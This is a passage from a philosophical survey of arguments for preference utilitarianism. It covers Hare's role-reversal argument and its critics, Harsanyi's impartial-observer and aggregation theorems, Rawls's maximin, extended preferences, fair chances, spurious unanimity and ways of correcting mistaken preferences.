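We can treat the two sets as points in space and find the ordinary distance between them by squaring the difference in each position, adding the squares and taking the square root. This distance is smallest when *x* is the average of the original preferences. For the teacher that average is −1/3, so again he should drive. The average always has the same sign as the total, so the method agrees with preference utilitarianism however many people are involved.

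But there are other ways of measuring distance. We could add up the plain differences without squaring them, as if measuring a walk along city blocks, or we could look only at the largest difference. Rabinowicz gives the example of someone whose preferences are (+6, 0, −3). The measures favour different revisions:

| Uniform preference | Differences from +6, 0, −3 | Sum of differences | Sum of squares | Largest difference |
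|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 0, 3 | **9** | 45 | 6 |
| +1 | 5, 1, 4 | 10 | **42** | 5 |
| +1.5 | 4.5, 1.5, 4.5 | 10.5 | 42.75 | **4.5** |

The average, +1, is the closest uniform preference only if we square the differences. If we use absolute differences, the closest is 0, and it would still be 0 if the person's +6 were +600.

In the teacher's case, squaring the differences gives −1/3 and plain differences give −2, so he should drive on either measure. If only the largest difference matters, the result is +1/2 and he should cycle. Plain differences give the middle preference, so the majority gets its way when an odd number of people are choosing between two options and nobody is indifferent. On the last measure, the person with the strongest preference gets their way. Squaring reproduces the rule of adding strengths, so someone who chooses it has in effect chosen utilitarianism. Plain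 differences reproduce counting heads, and the largest difference reproduces minimising the largest frustration. All three rules passed the swapping test in the original case, and none of them favours the teacher over his students.

Rabinowicz admits he can't explain why squaring should be the right choice. Squaring gives extra weight to large departures from what any one person wants. That looks like a concern for fairness, but utilitarians care only about total preference satisfaction. Elstein suggests squaring fits how we settle conflicts among our own preferences, where a very strong preference gets proportionately more weight. Many people do settle them this way, but that doesn't show they should treat conflicts between people the same way.

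It is also unclear why the teacher should change his preferences as little as possible. Someone who gives up a belief gives up something she takes to be true, so she has a reason not to give up more than she must. Giving up a preference involves no similar loss, unless preferences are beliefs about what is valuable. Rabinowicz suggests only that large changes of preference may be harder to make than small ones.

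Elstein's own proposal stays closer to Hare. The teacher extends all three preferences at once, rather than extending one and waiting to see whether it survives. So in every case, including the actual one, he has a preference of +4 for cycling and preferences of −3 and −2 against it. These do conflict, because they concern the same situation. He balances them and gets 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 in each case, so he ought to drive.

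For this to make sense, each of the three extended preferences must be a judgment that something counts for or against cycling, and the teacher reaches a verdict only after weighing them. If they were final verdicts, he would be judging both that he ought to cycle and that he ought not to. Rabinowicz prefers this version to his own but asks what entitles the teacher to universalize each preference separately, since Hare's requirement applies to moral judgments and a dislike of waiting isn't a moral judgment.

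Elstein replies that the teacher universalizes the dislike of waiting when he treats it as a moral reason. If the dislike is a reason against cycling in the case where he is John, it must be an equally good reason in the actual case, which is exactly similar. This is right, but someone can also consistently think that John's impatience gives no moral reason in either case, and Elstein's reply gives him no reason to change his mind.

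### Is there more than one situation?

Zeno Vendler (1988) thought there was no gap to fill. On his view, when the teacher imagines being John, with John's body, memories and wants, he is imagining the same situation from John's point of view, not a different one in which someone else is waiting. Vendler held that the "I" has no content of its own and that any set of experiences could fill it. If so, all three preferences concern a single situation, and they conflict in the ordinary way.

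This account of what we imagine is attractive because it is hard to say what would be different about a world in which the teacher was exactly like John and John was exactly like the teacher. But Rabinowicz argues that it makes Hare's position worse. Conditional reflection is plausible because people's concern for themselves extends to what might happen to them in other circumstances. If imagining John's position is only imagining John, then the teacher's concern for himself gives him no reason to take on John's preference, however vividly he pictures it.

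So Hare faces a dilemma. If the imagined situations differ from the actual one, the teacher may acquire the preferences, but they don't conflict. If there is only one situation, the preferences would conflict, but the teacher has no reason to acquire them. Krzysztof Saja proposed assuming that the imagined situations are real, but Rabinowicz rejects this in *Odwracanie ról* (2010). The assumption would seem to bring back the pretence that spoiled Persson's solution, since the teacher knows that he is not going to be John.

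Elstein thinks Vendler's metaphysics is harmless. We can describe a situation as a world together with a point of view on it, so the teacher and John are in different situations even though they share a world. Conditional reflection and universalizability then apply to these situations, and Elstein's own repair works as before. This restores the structure of the argument, but the teacher could still ask why he should care about a point of view he will never have. Hare's claim about the word "I" was supposed to answer this, and it is least convincing when nothing of the teacher remains in the person he is imagining.

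### Where preferences come in

Hare wrote that we must attend to preferences because moral judgments are prescriptive, and give them equal weight because moral judgments are universal. Gale accepts both features but denies that equal weight follows. Like the swapping test, universalizability allows a rule that gives priority to the worst-off person. On Hare's own account, it even allows a fanatic's rule, provided the fanatic would be willing to suffer under it if the roles were reversed.

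Gale is right about universalizability, but the equal weight in Hare's argument comes mainly from conditional reflection. This is supposed to give the teacher a preference exactly as strong as John's, which then belongs to the teacher as much as his wish to cycle does. The last step of the argument could still allow a rule that favours the worst off, if people may balance their own preferences in some way other than adding up their strengths.

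The teacher's own preferences count because Hare identifies having a preference with accepting a prescription. Other people's preferences count because of conditional reflection. Universalizability requires the teacher to combine them all in one judgment, but it would require the same for any other considerations he had started with.

Scanlon asked why only preferences should count, and Barry's forest campaigner could ask the same. Elstein answers that Scanlon assumes there are reasons independent of what anybody wants, which Hare denied. If Hare was right, preferences are the obvious basis for morality. But then the argument depends on a controversial theory of moral judgment as well as on the meaning of "ought", and those who believe in independent reasons can reject it at the first step.

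Hare hoped to reach a conclusion that nobody could rationally reject. Sobel, in *'Objective Prescriptions', a Possible 'Patch' for Universal Prescriptivism*, describes the imaginary beings Hare called archangels, who know everything relevant, reason perfectly and have no bias towards themselves. If Hare's argument works, archangels would never disagree about what anyone ought to do, and moral judgments would be objective in that sense even though no moral facts make them true. Sobel denies that Hare's premises are true solely because of what "ought" and "I" mean. If Sobel is right, an archangel could reject a premise without misunderstanding either word.

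### People who make no moral judgments

Even if true, Hare's premises apply only to people who make moral judgments. An amoralist, in Hare's sense, makes none, and according to Munzer, Hare acknowledged that his theory can't rule this position out. Suppose the teacher is an amoralist with an excellent imagination. He may have all the preferences that conditional reflection requires, including a strong aversion to being kept waiting if he were John. But he doesn't need a single prescription that covers every case, so his preferences don't conflict and he gets on his bicycle.

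Hare tried to show that the amoralist is usually being imprudent. He argued that people generally do better for themselves if they have grown up with firm moral principles, even though acting on them isn't always in their interest. This gives parents a reason to teach their children to be honest, but it gives a secure adult little reason to start weighing everyone's preferences equally. The argument is also limited by its appeal to self-interest, as contractarian arguments are.

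A related worry is that people could make judgments about how to act using a word similar to "ought" that doesn't require them to universalize. If Hare's conclusion depends on the meaning of "ought", they can avoid it by using the other word. In response, Elstein gives up Hare's claim that universalizability matters because it is part of our moral concepts. He argues, following Kant, that nobody can act for reasons at all without it. If the teacher thinks that his wish matters more because it is his, he relies on some norm about whose wishes matter, and Elstein holds that the most basic norms can't depend on who anyone in particular is.

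An egoist can agree with that last claim, since "Everyone should satisfy their own preferences" doesn't depend on who anyone is either. Elstein needs the stronger claim that everybody shares the same basic reasons, so that John's dislike of waiting gives the teacher a reason too. As with Gewirth's argument about what any agent must want, it is much easier to show that each person must take some reasons seriously than to show that everyone must take the same ones seriously.

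In *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, Daskal (2019) keeps Hare's method but claims less for it. He is unsure whether conditional reflection holds for preferences in general, so he works with what people would be inclined to prescribe if they were well informed, including about matters of value. This can differ somewhat from what they say they want. If Mary has grown up believing that her time is worth nothing, the teacher may have to give her interests more weight than she does.

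Daskal thinks this restricted argument limits which moral judgments a person can accept, but doesn't establish utilitarianism. He thinks it could also support a larger argument of the kind Harsanyi and Gibbard have given. When someone complains about an arrangement, they reply that he would have agreed to it under fair conditions, before knowing how it would affect him. He may answer that he doesn't care what he would have agreed to. Daskal's version of conditional reflection is meant to show that he should care, but what people would agree to under those conditions depends on how they ought to choose when they don't know who they will be.

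## Harsanyi's arguments from risk and unanimity

Harsanyi thought that people who don't know who they will be should choose as they would in any other gamble. He published this argument in 1953, and in 1955 he published a second one that doesn't require anyone to imagine being somebody else. In both, he used expected utility theory to defend adding up different people's preferences.

### An equal chance of being anyone

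If a poor person recommends an income distribution that heavily favours the poor, nobody else can tell whether she has set her own interests aside. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato ask us to suppose that she doesn't know her income, or anything else about herself that could bias her, so that she can't be favouring herself whatever she recommends.

Harsanyi imagined an observer who has an equal chance of taking each person's place. If she takes John's place, she gets his tastes as well as his circumstances. The argument has three premises:

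1. The observer's preferences obey expected utility theory.
2. One option is morally better than another if and only if she would prefer it, given her equal chance of being each person affected.
3. When she considers being a particular person, she ranks the options as that person does. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance.

Persson borrowed this model when he tried to repair Hare's argument, so it gives the same result for the cycling example. Cycling has an expected utility of −1/3, and the observer would prefer the teacher to drive. Harsanyi can use the pretence of ignorance, which didn't fit Hare's argument, because he thinks a choice made in this kind of ignorance expresses the moral point of view. The observer maximizes average utility, which always favours the same option as total utility when the number of people is fixed.

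Preferences count in this argument because of the principle of acceptance. An observer who cared only about exercise could satisfy the other two premises. She would want the teacher to cycle because that gives her a one-in-three chance of some exercise.

Harsanyi defended the principle as a form of consumer sovereignty, the view that a person's own preferences define their interests. Greaves and Lederman reply in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016) that this doesn't show the principle is true. A man can fully accept that a woman should choose her own dinner and still prefer that he eat the fish if he were her and had her taste for meat.

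### Comparing one life with another

The principle of acceptance determines how the observer ranks the options within Ann's life, but not how much the differences between them matter compared with differences in Bob's life. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.5, on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. The observer must convert this scale to her own. If she assigns 0.3 to being Ann with a coconut and 0.9 to being Ann with a banana, then being Ann with an apple gets 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If she instead assigns 0.5 to being Ann with a banana, being Ann with an apple gets 0.4, even though Ann's preferences about fruit are the same in both cases.

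The observer therefore needs preferences between being Ann, with Ann's tastes, and being Bob, with his. Philosophers call these extended preferences. Some doubt that they make sense, since Ann could not have been Bob. The legal theorist Matthew Adler treats them as judgments about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman think this abandons the project of basing interpersonal comparisons on preferences.

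They solve the puzzle by comparing it with one about belief. The philosopher John Perry once noticed that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar, but didn't realise it was him. He straightened the sack in his trolley only when he came to believe "I am making a mess", which is different from believing that John Perry is making one. Similarly, Ann can prefer being Bob to being herself without preferring the impossible state of affairs in which Ann is Bob. She can do this while knowing that she is Ann, because people often prefer things they know to be false, as when a sick person would prefer to be well.

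This seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can form such preferences accurately. Mongin and Pivato point out that Alice could imagine some of what mattered to Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all of it. They also think it becomes unclear who is making the judgment if the observer ignores all her own preferences.

A bigger problem is that people's extended preferences differ. In an example that Greaves and Lederman take from the philosopher John Broome, Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil does the opposite. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a banker with a banker's values, and Neil would rather be the banker.

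Harsanyi thought that such disagreements would disappear, and everyone would rank the lives alike, if the descriptions of the lives included whatever caused Olga and Neil to have different values. But adding a cause to the description of a life doesn't remove its effect on the person comparing the lives. The causes that made Olga value academic life also make her prefer the life of an academic who has an academic's values and acquired them in the usual way.

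Greaves and Lederman show that extended preferences can even force us to rank lives in a circle. Suppose that everyone, including Olga and Neil, would rather be Olga working as a banker than Neil working as a banker, and would rather be Neil working as an academic than Olga working as an academic. If we respect what Olga and Neil each want for their own lives, as well as what everyone agrees on, we get four comparisons:

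- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because everyone agrees.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because everyone agrees.

These can't all be true, because together they imply that Olga as an academic is better off than herself. The principle of acceptance would prevent the circle by requiring Olga to prefer banking when she imagines being Neil. But she may think so little of a banker's values that she would want them frustrated if they were hers. The ordinary requirements of consistency and full information allow this.

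One could require rational people's extended preferences to match the facts about who is better off. If rational people can still disagree about whether Olga's life is better than Neil's, then neither life is better and they aren't equally good, so we can't compare them. In a large population, a single person who rationally thinks education is a curse would prevent us from saying that more education makes a life better. If rational people can't disagree, the theory becomes circular, because preferences are rational only if they match the truth about who is better off, and that truth is supposed to depend on what rational people prefer. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about arithmetic.

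None of this makes interpersonal comparisons doubtful in general. When someone gives $5 towards a child's mosquito net, the child's expected gain is obviously much larger than the donor's loss. Hedonists can try to explain this by comparing what the donor and the child feel, but Greaves and Lederman's argument is a problem for those who want to explain it using only preferences.

### Rawls's original position

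In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. In his original position, the parties choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their social class, their talents and their ideas about how to live. Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being anyone, but Rawls denied that ignorance is a reason to treat every possibility as equally likely. He thought the parties should make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin.

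Consider again the rule that gives a thousand people a well-being of 11 and one person a well-being of 1, and the alternative that gives everyone 10. Harsanyi's observer would choose the first rule, because its average is about 10.99. Maximin favours the second, because 10 is better than 1. (Rawls would compare shares of primary goods instead of well-being, but his rule works in the same way.)

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin is an absurd way to make decisions. Someone who followed it would turn down a wonderful job in Chicago for a dreary one in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule but thought it suited the original position, where people have no probabilities to rely on and could end up with an intolerable life. This defence is stronger when the worst outcome is slavery, which is intolerable, than when it is a well-being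 of 1 on an unspecified scale, which may not be.

Harsanyi could stipulate that the chances are equal, to give everyone equal weight. Mongin and Pivato object that this defeats the purpose of the thought experiment, which was to derive a moral conclusion from ignorance with as few moral assumptions as possible. But if observers form their own probabilities, they may give different people different weights. Observers may also differ in how willing they are to take risks. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that Harsanyi and Rawls each expected all rational people to agree on one rule, and that critics have asked how anyone could know this.

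Stipulating equal chances seems reasonable, since anyone who wants an impartial morality has to assume it somewhere. The more doubtful step is to treat a loss one person suffers for others' benefit like a loss someone risks for her own benefit. The person with a well-being of 1 never took the gamble, and she may not care that she would have taken it behind the veil.

### Unanimity without a veil

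Harsanyi's second argument has no observer. It concerns prospects, which are options with uncertain results, such as a coin toss between two outcomes. It also has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among prospects obey expected utility theory.
2. The moral ranking of prospects also obeys it.
3. The Pareto principle holds for prospects. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good, and if someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the preferred one is better.

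Harsanyi concluded that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive this result using an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has a utility of 0.8 for Bob. The moral scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. We want to find *x*, the moral value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

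Now compare two ways of tossing a coin:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Separate | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob gets a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both prospects, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. They are both indifferent, so by the Pareto principle the prospects are equally good.

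We then find the value of each outcome in the second prospect. Suppose that giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut has a moral value of 0.4. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), and Bob gets a coconut either way. So giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut has a moral value of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose also that giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut has a moral value of 0.6. By the same reasoning, giving Bob a strawberry and Ann a coconut has a moral value of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

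The expected moral value of the first prospect is half of *x*, because tails is worth 0. That of the second is half of 0.24 plus half of 0.48. Since the prospects are equally good, *x* = 0.24 + 0.48 = 0.72. In general,

moral value = 0.4 × Ann's utility + 0.6 × Bob's utility

Harsanyi's adding up of people's utilities comes mainly from expected utility theory, which adds up the values of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The Pareto principle lets us replace a prospect in which two people may both benefit with one in which either may benefit alone.

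The Pareto principle also makes preferences count. Ranking prospects by the expected number of hours people spend exercising would obey expected utility theory without giving any weight to what people want, but the Pareto principle excludes such a ranking. It also excludes any value independent of individuals' preferences, including what Harsanyi called "impersonal cultural values". Barry's forest campaigner, who thinks the forest would matter even if nobody cared about it, has no reason to accept this exclusion.

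Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow Broome in stating the Pareto principle in terms of what is better for people instead of what they prefer. The derivation works just as well, so a hedonist can use it to defend adding up pleasure. Harsanyi's theorem therefore gives us a reason to add up what is good for people, but it doesn't help us choose between preferences and pleasure as accounts of that good.

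### Where the weights come from

The premises allow Bob's utility to count one and a half times as much as Ann's, as it does in the example. Someone who always doubles the teacher's utility, and so tells him to cycle, can satisfy all three premises.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If swapping Ann's level with Bob's never makes an outcome better or worse, then raising Ann from one level to another must add exactly as much moral value as raising Bob between the same two levels. One scale therefore works for both of them.

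This principle is useful only if we can say when Ann and Bob are at the same level, and the theorem doesn't supply that comparison. Harsanyi thought that anyone who obeys the premises must at least act as if they could compare people, just as a rational gambler acts as if they had assigned probabilities. That is true, but someone who cares more about Bob for no good reason also acts as if Bob had more at stake. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that he established at most a weighted version of utilitarianism.

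Harsanyi's theorem still holds approximately when a decision-maker sometimes violates the Pareto principle. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a decision-maker who sometimes goes against a unanimous preference, but never by more than a fixed amount on their own utility scale. Their utility function then never differs from some weighted sum of individual utilities by more than half that amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, violations of at most 0.1 leave every value within 0.05 of the weighted sum.

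The weights also become harder to interpret when people have preferences about one another. If a rich woman favours higher taxes on the rich, it's unclear whether such a policy makes her better off, because it reduces her own consumption. Harsanyi excluded hostile preferences such as malice, but kind ones also cause difficulties. If Ann wants Bob to eat well, counting both her preference and his appears to count his dinner twice.

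Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, therefore drops the Pareto principle and instead requires society to defer to a person's own preferences whenever only that person's outcome is at stake. He assumes that people's preferences about their own lives are separable from their preferences about others, and that everyone, including society, obeys expected utility theory. It follows that moral value is a weighted sum of what people want for themselves. On this view, your wish that the sick stranger recover doesn't add to the total and can only affect how much weight the stranger gets.

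Mori then derives the weights from people's concern for one another. If three people would give Bob one, two and four times as much weight as Ann, Mori takes the geometric mean, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, and gives Bob twice as much weight. This is an ingenious way to base interpersonal comparisons on preferences, but it requires everyone to care at least a little about everyone else and to want for others what those people want for themselves, which Mori admits is a strong assumption. Even if people did care in this way, they might all give Ann too little weight because they shared a prejudice against her.

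### Whether the utilities measure well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximize total well-being, but Harsanyi's utilities come from people's attitudes to gambles. A person's utility is higher when she is better off, but it might not rise in proportion to her well-being.

Suppose, following Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, that utility is the square root of well-being. We have to choose between an outcome in which Ann and Bob each have a well-being of 5 and one in which Ann has 10 and Bob has 0:

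| Outcome (Ann, Bob) | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16 |

A utilitarian thinks these outcomes are equally good, but the first has the higher total utility. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's theorem and the square-root scale is a prioritarian, which means they give more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

The same scale also makes people cautious about risks to their own well-being. With square roots, a well-being of 5 for certain has a utility of about 2.24, while an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of about 1.58. So Harsanyi's theorem links our attitude to inequality with the attitude to risk that is right for each person. To reach utilitarianism, we have to add what Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a prospect is better for someone exactly when their expected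 well-being is higher. This seems doubtful at first, because it implies that staking all your well-being on an even chance of doubling it is never worse for you than keeping what you have.

Broome and Greaves respond that we have no clear idea of amounts of well-being before we choose a way to measure them. If someone says that one box is twice the size of another, you don't know whether they mean the length of its sides, the area of its faces or its volume. Greaves thinks that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate when the early utilitarians used it, and that Harsanyi was free to make it precise. Broome thinks gambles are the most natural measure, because we can use them to weigh gains against losses. If Ann would accept two chances of a loss in exchange for one chance of a gain, it makes sense to say that the gain matters twice as much to her as the loss. Bernoulli's hypothesis then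 holds because of how we have measured well-being.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a different reply. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up well-being, and suppose that she can extend this ranking to risky prospects while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. They prove that, under some technical conditions, her measure of well-being must match the one based on gambles. But a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of well-being could use the same reasoning to show that the square roots match the measure based on gambles. Which of them can extend their ranking depends on people's attitudes to risk, so the result makes Harsanyi's position coherent but gives the prioritarian no reason to adopt it.

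Preference utilitarians who care about the strength of preferences can avoid some of this dispute by defining strength in terms of the gambles people would accept. They then don't have to show that utility measures anything else, but they do have to explain why someone's attitude to risk should affect what they receive. Suppose Ann values £5 as much as an 80% chance of £10, and Bob values it only as much as a 50% chance. If we count £0 as 0 and £10 as 1 for each of them, the first £5 is worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.5 to Bob, so a single £5 note should go to Ann. That is reasonable if she is cautious because the first £5 would make an unusually large difference to her life, but harder to accept if she just finds uncertainty unpleasant.

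### Fair chances

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond argued that morality shouldn't obey expected utility theory. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. If giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, then expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin between them is equally good, because its expected value is the average of two equal numbers. Diamond thought that tossing the coin was better than giving Ann the kidney outright, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

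Diamond's objection doesn't affect the Pareto principle, since Ann prefers getting the kidney for certain and Bob prefers the coin toss. He rejected the second premise, in particular the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that a lottery between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either.

*Rational Bargaining* (2026) defends the axiom by asking what else might make the coin attractive: people care about procedures, the decision-maker might be biased, and a coin is a convenient way to break a tie. To exclude the last reason, we can suppose that tossing the coin has a cost and ask how much we should pay. Only one person can have the kidney, whether or not we toss a coin.

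This test is useful, but it doesn't settle the matter. If everybody knows that the doctor is unbiased and a lottery would slightly delay the operation, someone who still favours the lottery thinks that Bob's chance is worth something in itself. But if Ann wins, they have to explain why they wouldn't toss again, since they preferred a toss to giving her the kidney. They can answer that Bob has now had his chance, but this means that the value of an outcome depends partly on how it came about. A defender of expected utility theory can accept this by treating "Ann wins a fair lottery" and "the doctor picks Ann" as different outcomes. This saves the axiom, but Harsanyi's derivation also requires separating the outcomes for Ann from those for Bob, which becomes harder.

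Economists have also built fairness into their models. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) describes a planner who chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the weighted utilities, and whose choices agree with Diamond's view.

People who care about equality may instead reject the derivation's comparison of the two coin tosses. In the first, Ann and Bob either both get fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the second, exactly one of them is disappointed. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the Pareto principle treats the tosses as equally good. An egalitarian can prefer the first because it is less likely to leave one person much better off than the other.

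### Agreement that rests on different beliefs

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees about the probabilities. This assumption is reasonable for roulette but not for horse races, where people often bet because they disagree.

Suppose Ann and Bob bet on tomorrow's weather. On a common scale, the winner will gain 10 units of utility and the loser will lose 12. Ann is 90% sure it will rain and Bob is 90% sure it won't, so each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8. Both prefer to bet, so the Pareto principle for prospects implies that betting is better. But their total utility will fall by 2 whether or not it rains.

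The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Voters disagree about an amendment, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view. Both sides support a two-thirds majority rule because each expects to win under it. At least one side must be wrong, so their agreement on the rule is little evidence that it is a good one.

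In a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, Broome points out that Harsanyi's premises are inconsistent when people disagree about probabilities. Considering only the preferences people would have if they were well informed doesn't solve this, because well-informed people can reasonably disagree about, for example, how likely Scotland is to leave the United Kingdom. Broome concludes that we should give up the Pareto principle for prospects and keep it only for complete histories of the world, which involve no uncertainty. But then we can't use Harsanyi's coin tosses to show that we should add up people's utilities.

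A better solution may be to apply the principle only to prospects whose probabilities everyone accepts. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler defended a version of this in 2004. The derivation for Ann and Bob still works, because it uses only coin tosses and other gambles with known odds. The restriction also makes sense because, if Ann and Bob agree about the odds, their preferences reflect what they want. If they disagree, at least one of them may be making a mistake, which we don't have to accept in order to respect their tastes.

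Recent results suggest that the restriction has limits. Some people assign an event a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that two politicians with the same range can still agree on a policy for conflicting reasons. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that an unrestricted Pareto principle is difficult to satisfy without ignoring some people, even if society can take account of people's beliefs in flexible ways.

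Harsanyi also used an argument, first developed by Marcus Fleming, that avoids probability. It assumes that when only two people are affected, which outcome is better doesn't depend on anyone else's situation. We can then choose a small gain for Ann as a unit and measure other people's gains by how many such units they are worth. Moral value is the total number of units. But these units measure how much each gain matters morally, so a preference utilitarian would still have to show that they correspond to how strongly people want things.

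### Whether preferences can do all the work

Broome asks whether any version of utilitarianism could be based entirely on preferences. Anyone who thinks so has to define "preference" carefully. Broome prefers getting up early on Saturdays to lying in bed, in the sense that he thinks getting up would be better for him, even though he is sometimes disposed to stay in bed. If preferences are judgments about what is better, they can't also determine what is better, so a theory based entirely on preferences has to rely on people's dispositions to choose.

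Preference utilitarianism also needs a way to measure the strength of those dispositions. Hare seems to have thought of strength as something we experience, but most preferences are too minor for that. Broome prefers a salary of £120,000 to one of £119,950, and £119,950 to £119,900, without having time to feel either preference. He thinks gambles solve this problem for a single person. Using gambles as the measure doesn't follow from anyone's preferences, but a preference utilitarian can reasonably add it to the theory as the most natural option.

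Comparing benefits between people is harder. Broome rejects Harsanyi's extended preferences for the reasons that Olga and Neil illustrate, and notes that Harsanyi didn't rely on them when discussing a real case. To compare his benefit from a new car with a friend's benefit from a sailboat, Harsanyi proposed to imagine having the friend's skill and love of sailing, and to estimate how much utility the boat would then give him. This method seems sensible, but it treats the benefit as something that already exists for him to estimate, not as something that depends on whether he prefers his friend's life to his own.

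Binmore's evolutionary theory holds that people who copy their more successful neighbours will eventually make the same comparisons of how much different people benefit. Broome replies that this would explain why people come to believe that the powerful benefit more from good things, but would give no reason to think that this belief is true.

He concludes that preference utilitarianism fails, because interpersonal comparisons require a theory of what is good for people that doesn't come from their preferences. He would keep Harsanyi's theorems and use them to add up people's good, whatever that turns out to be.

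Greaves and Lederman are more hopeful and suggest two alternatives to extended preferences. One is to compare people by the structure of their preferences, for example by setting everyone's best outcome at 1 and their worst at 0. This treats everyone equally in one sense, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst outcomes, so a person who is mildly interested in everything would count for as much as someone who cares passionately.

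The other option is to say that some people want things more than others do, and that this is a basic fact about them. We talk this way when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. If there are such facts, John's dislike of waiting might really be three-quarters as strong as the teacher's wish to cycle, whether or not any observer imagines being both of them. But philosophers have barely begun to explain what these facts consist in or how we could discover them.

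## Preferences based on ignorance or error

Even if we knew exactly how strongly people want things, we would still have to decide how to treat wants that rest on mistakes. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Ahmed wants to catch the 7:00 train and believes he has to leave home at 6:00. In fact he could leave at 6:30, and he would rather spend the extra half hour at home. Because of his mistake, he prefers leaving at 6:00 even though it isn't better for him.

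We can correct Ahmed using only his own aims. He wants to catch the train and to stay at home as long as possible, and he is wrong about how to do both. In *On Preferences and Promises*, Regan (1985) describes a similar mistake. Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, not knowing that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Mill thought that some mistakes of this kind could even justify force. Qizilbash recalls Mill's case of someone about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. We might seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

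Preference utilitarians can handle these cases by counting only ultimate preferences, meaning preferences for things people want for their own sake. They have a reason to do this anyway. Suppose Jones wants to visit Brown, a friend who lives far away, and so also wants a ticket, a day off work and somewhere to stay. If each of these wants counted separately, visiting Brown would matter more than visiting an equally dear friend next door, just because it takes more planning.

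The question is harder when learning the facts would change someone's ultimate preferences. Greaves and Lederman note that some theorists require corrected preferences to match the person's actual fundamental values, while others allow those values to change. But they exclude any standard of rationality that depends on a prior view of what is good for people. If we call someone irrational for wanting to spend his life counting blades of grass because we think such a life is worthless, our theory no longer rests on preferences.

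### Four ways to correct a preference

Philosophers have proposed several filters, or tests a preference must pass before it counts. We can compare them using a case adapted from Regan. Clara wants to achieve something as an artist. She acquired this desire as a child because she wrongly believed that her parents would love her only if she excelled at painting. She now wants artistic achievement for its own sake.

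Harsanyi set out his filter in his essay in Sen and Williams's volume. He started from a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that people's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. He still thought people could want things that are bad for them, but only in the sense that those things conflict with their own preferences "at some deeper level".

He therefore distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences. Someone's true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Only these count towards social utility. (Harsanyi didn't conclude that we should force people to follow their true preferences. According to Qizilbash, he would allow coercion only to prevent "utterly intolerable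 damage".)

Ahmed has a deeper preference, since he wants to be at home longer, but Clara may not. If learning the truth about her parents would make her stop wanting to paint, this doesn't show that she had a desire opposed to painting all along. The requirement about her state of mind also needs defending. People choose differently when they are calm, grieving or in love, and calling one of these moods the most conducive to rational choice requires a view about how people ought to choose. Harsanyi's later definition, which Qizilbash quotes, leaves out this requirement, so people need only have the relevant information and make full use of it.

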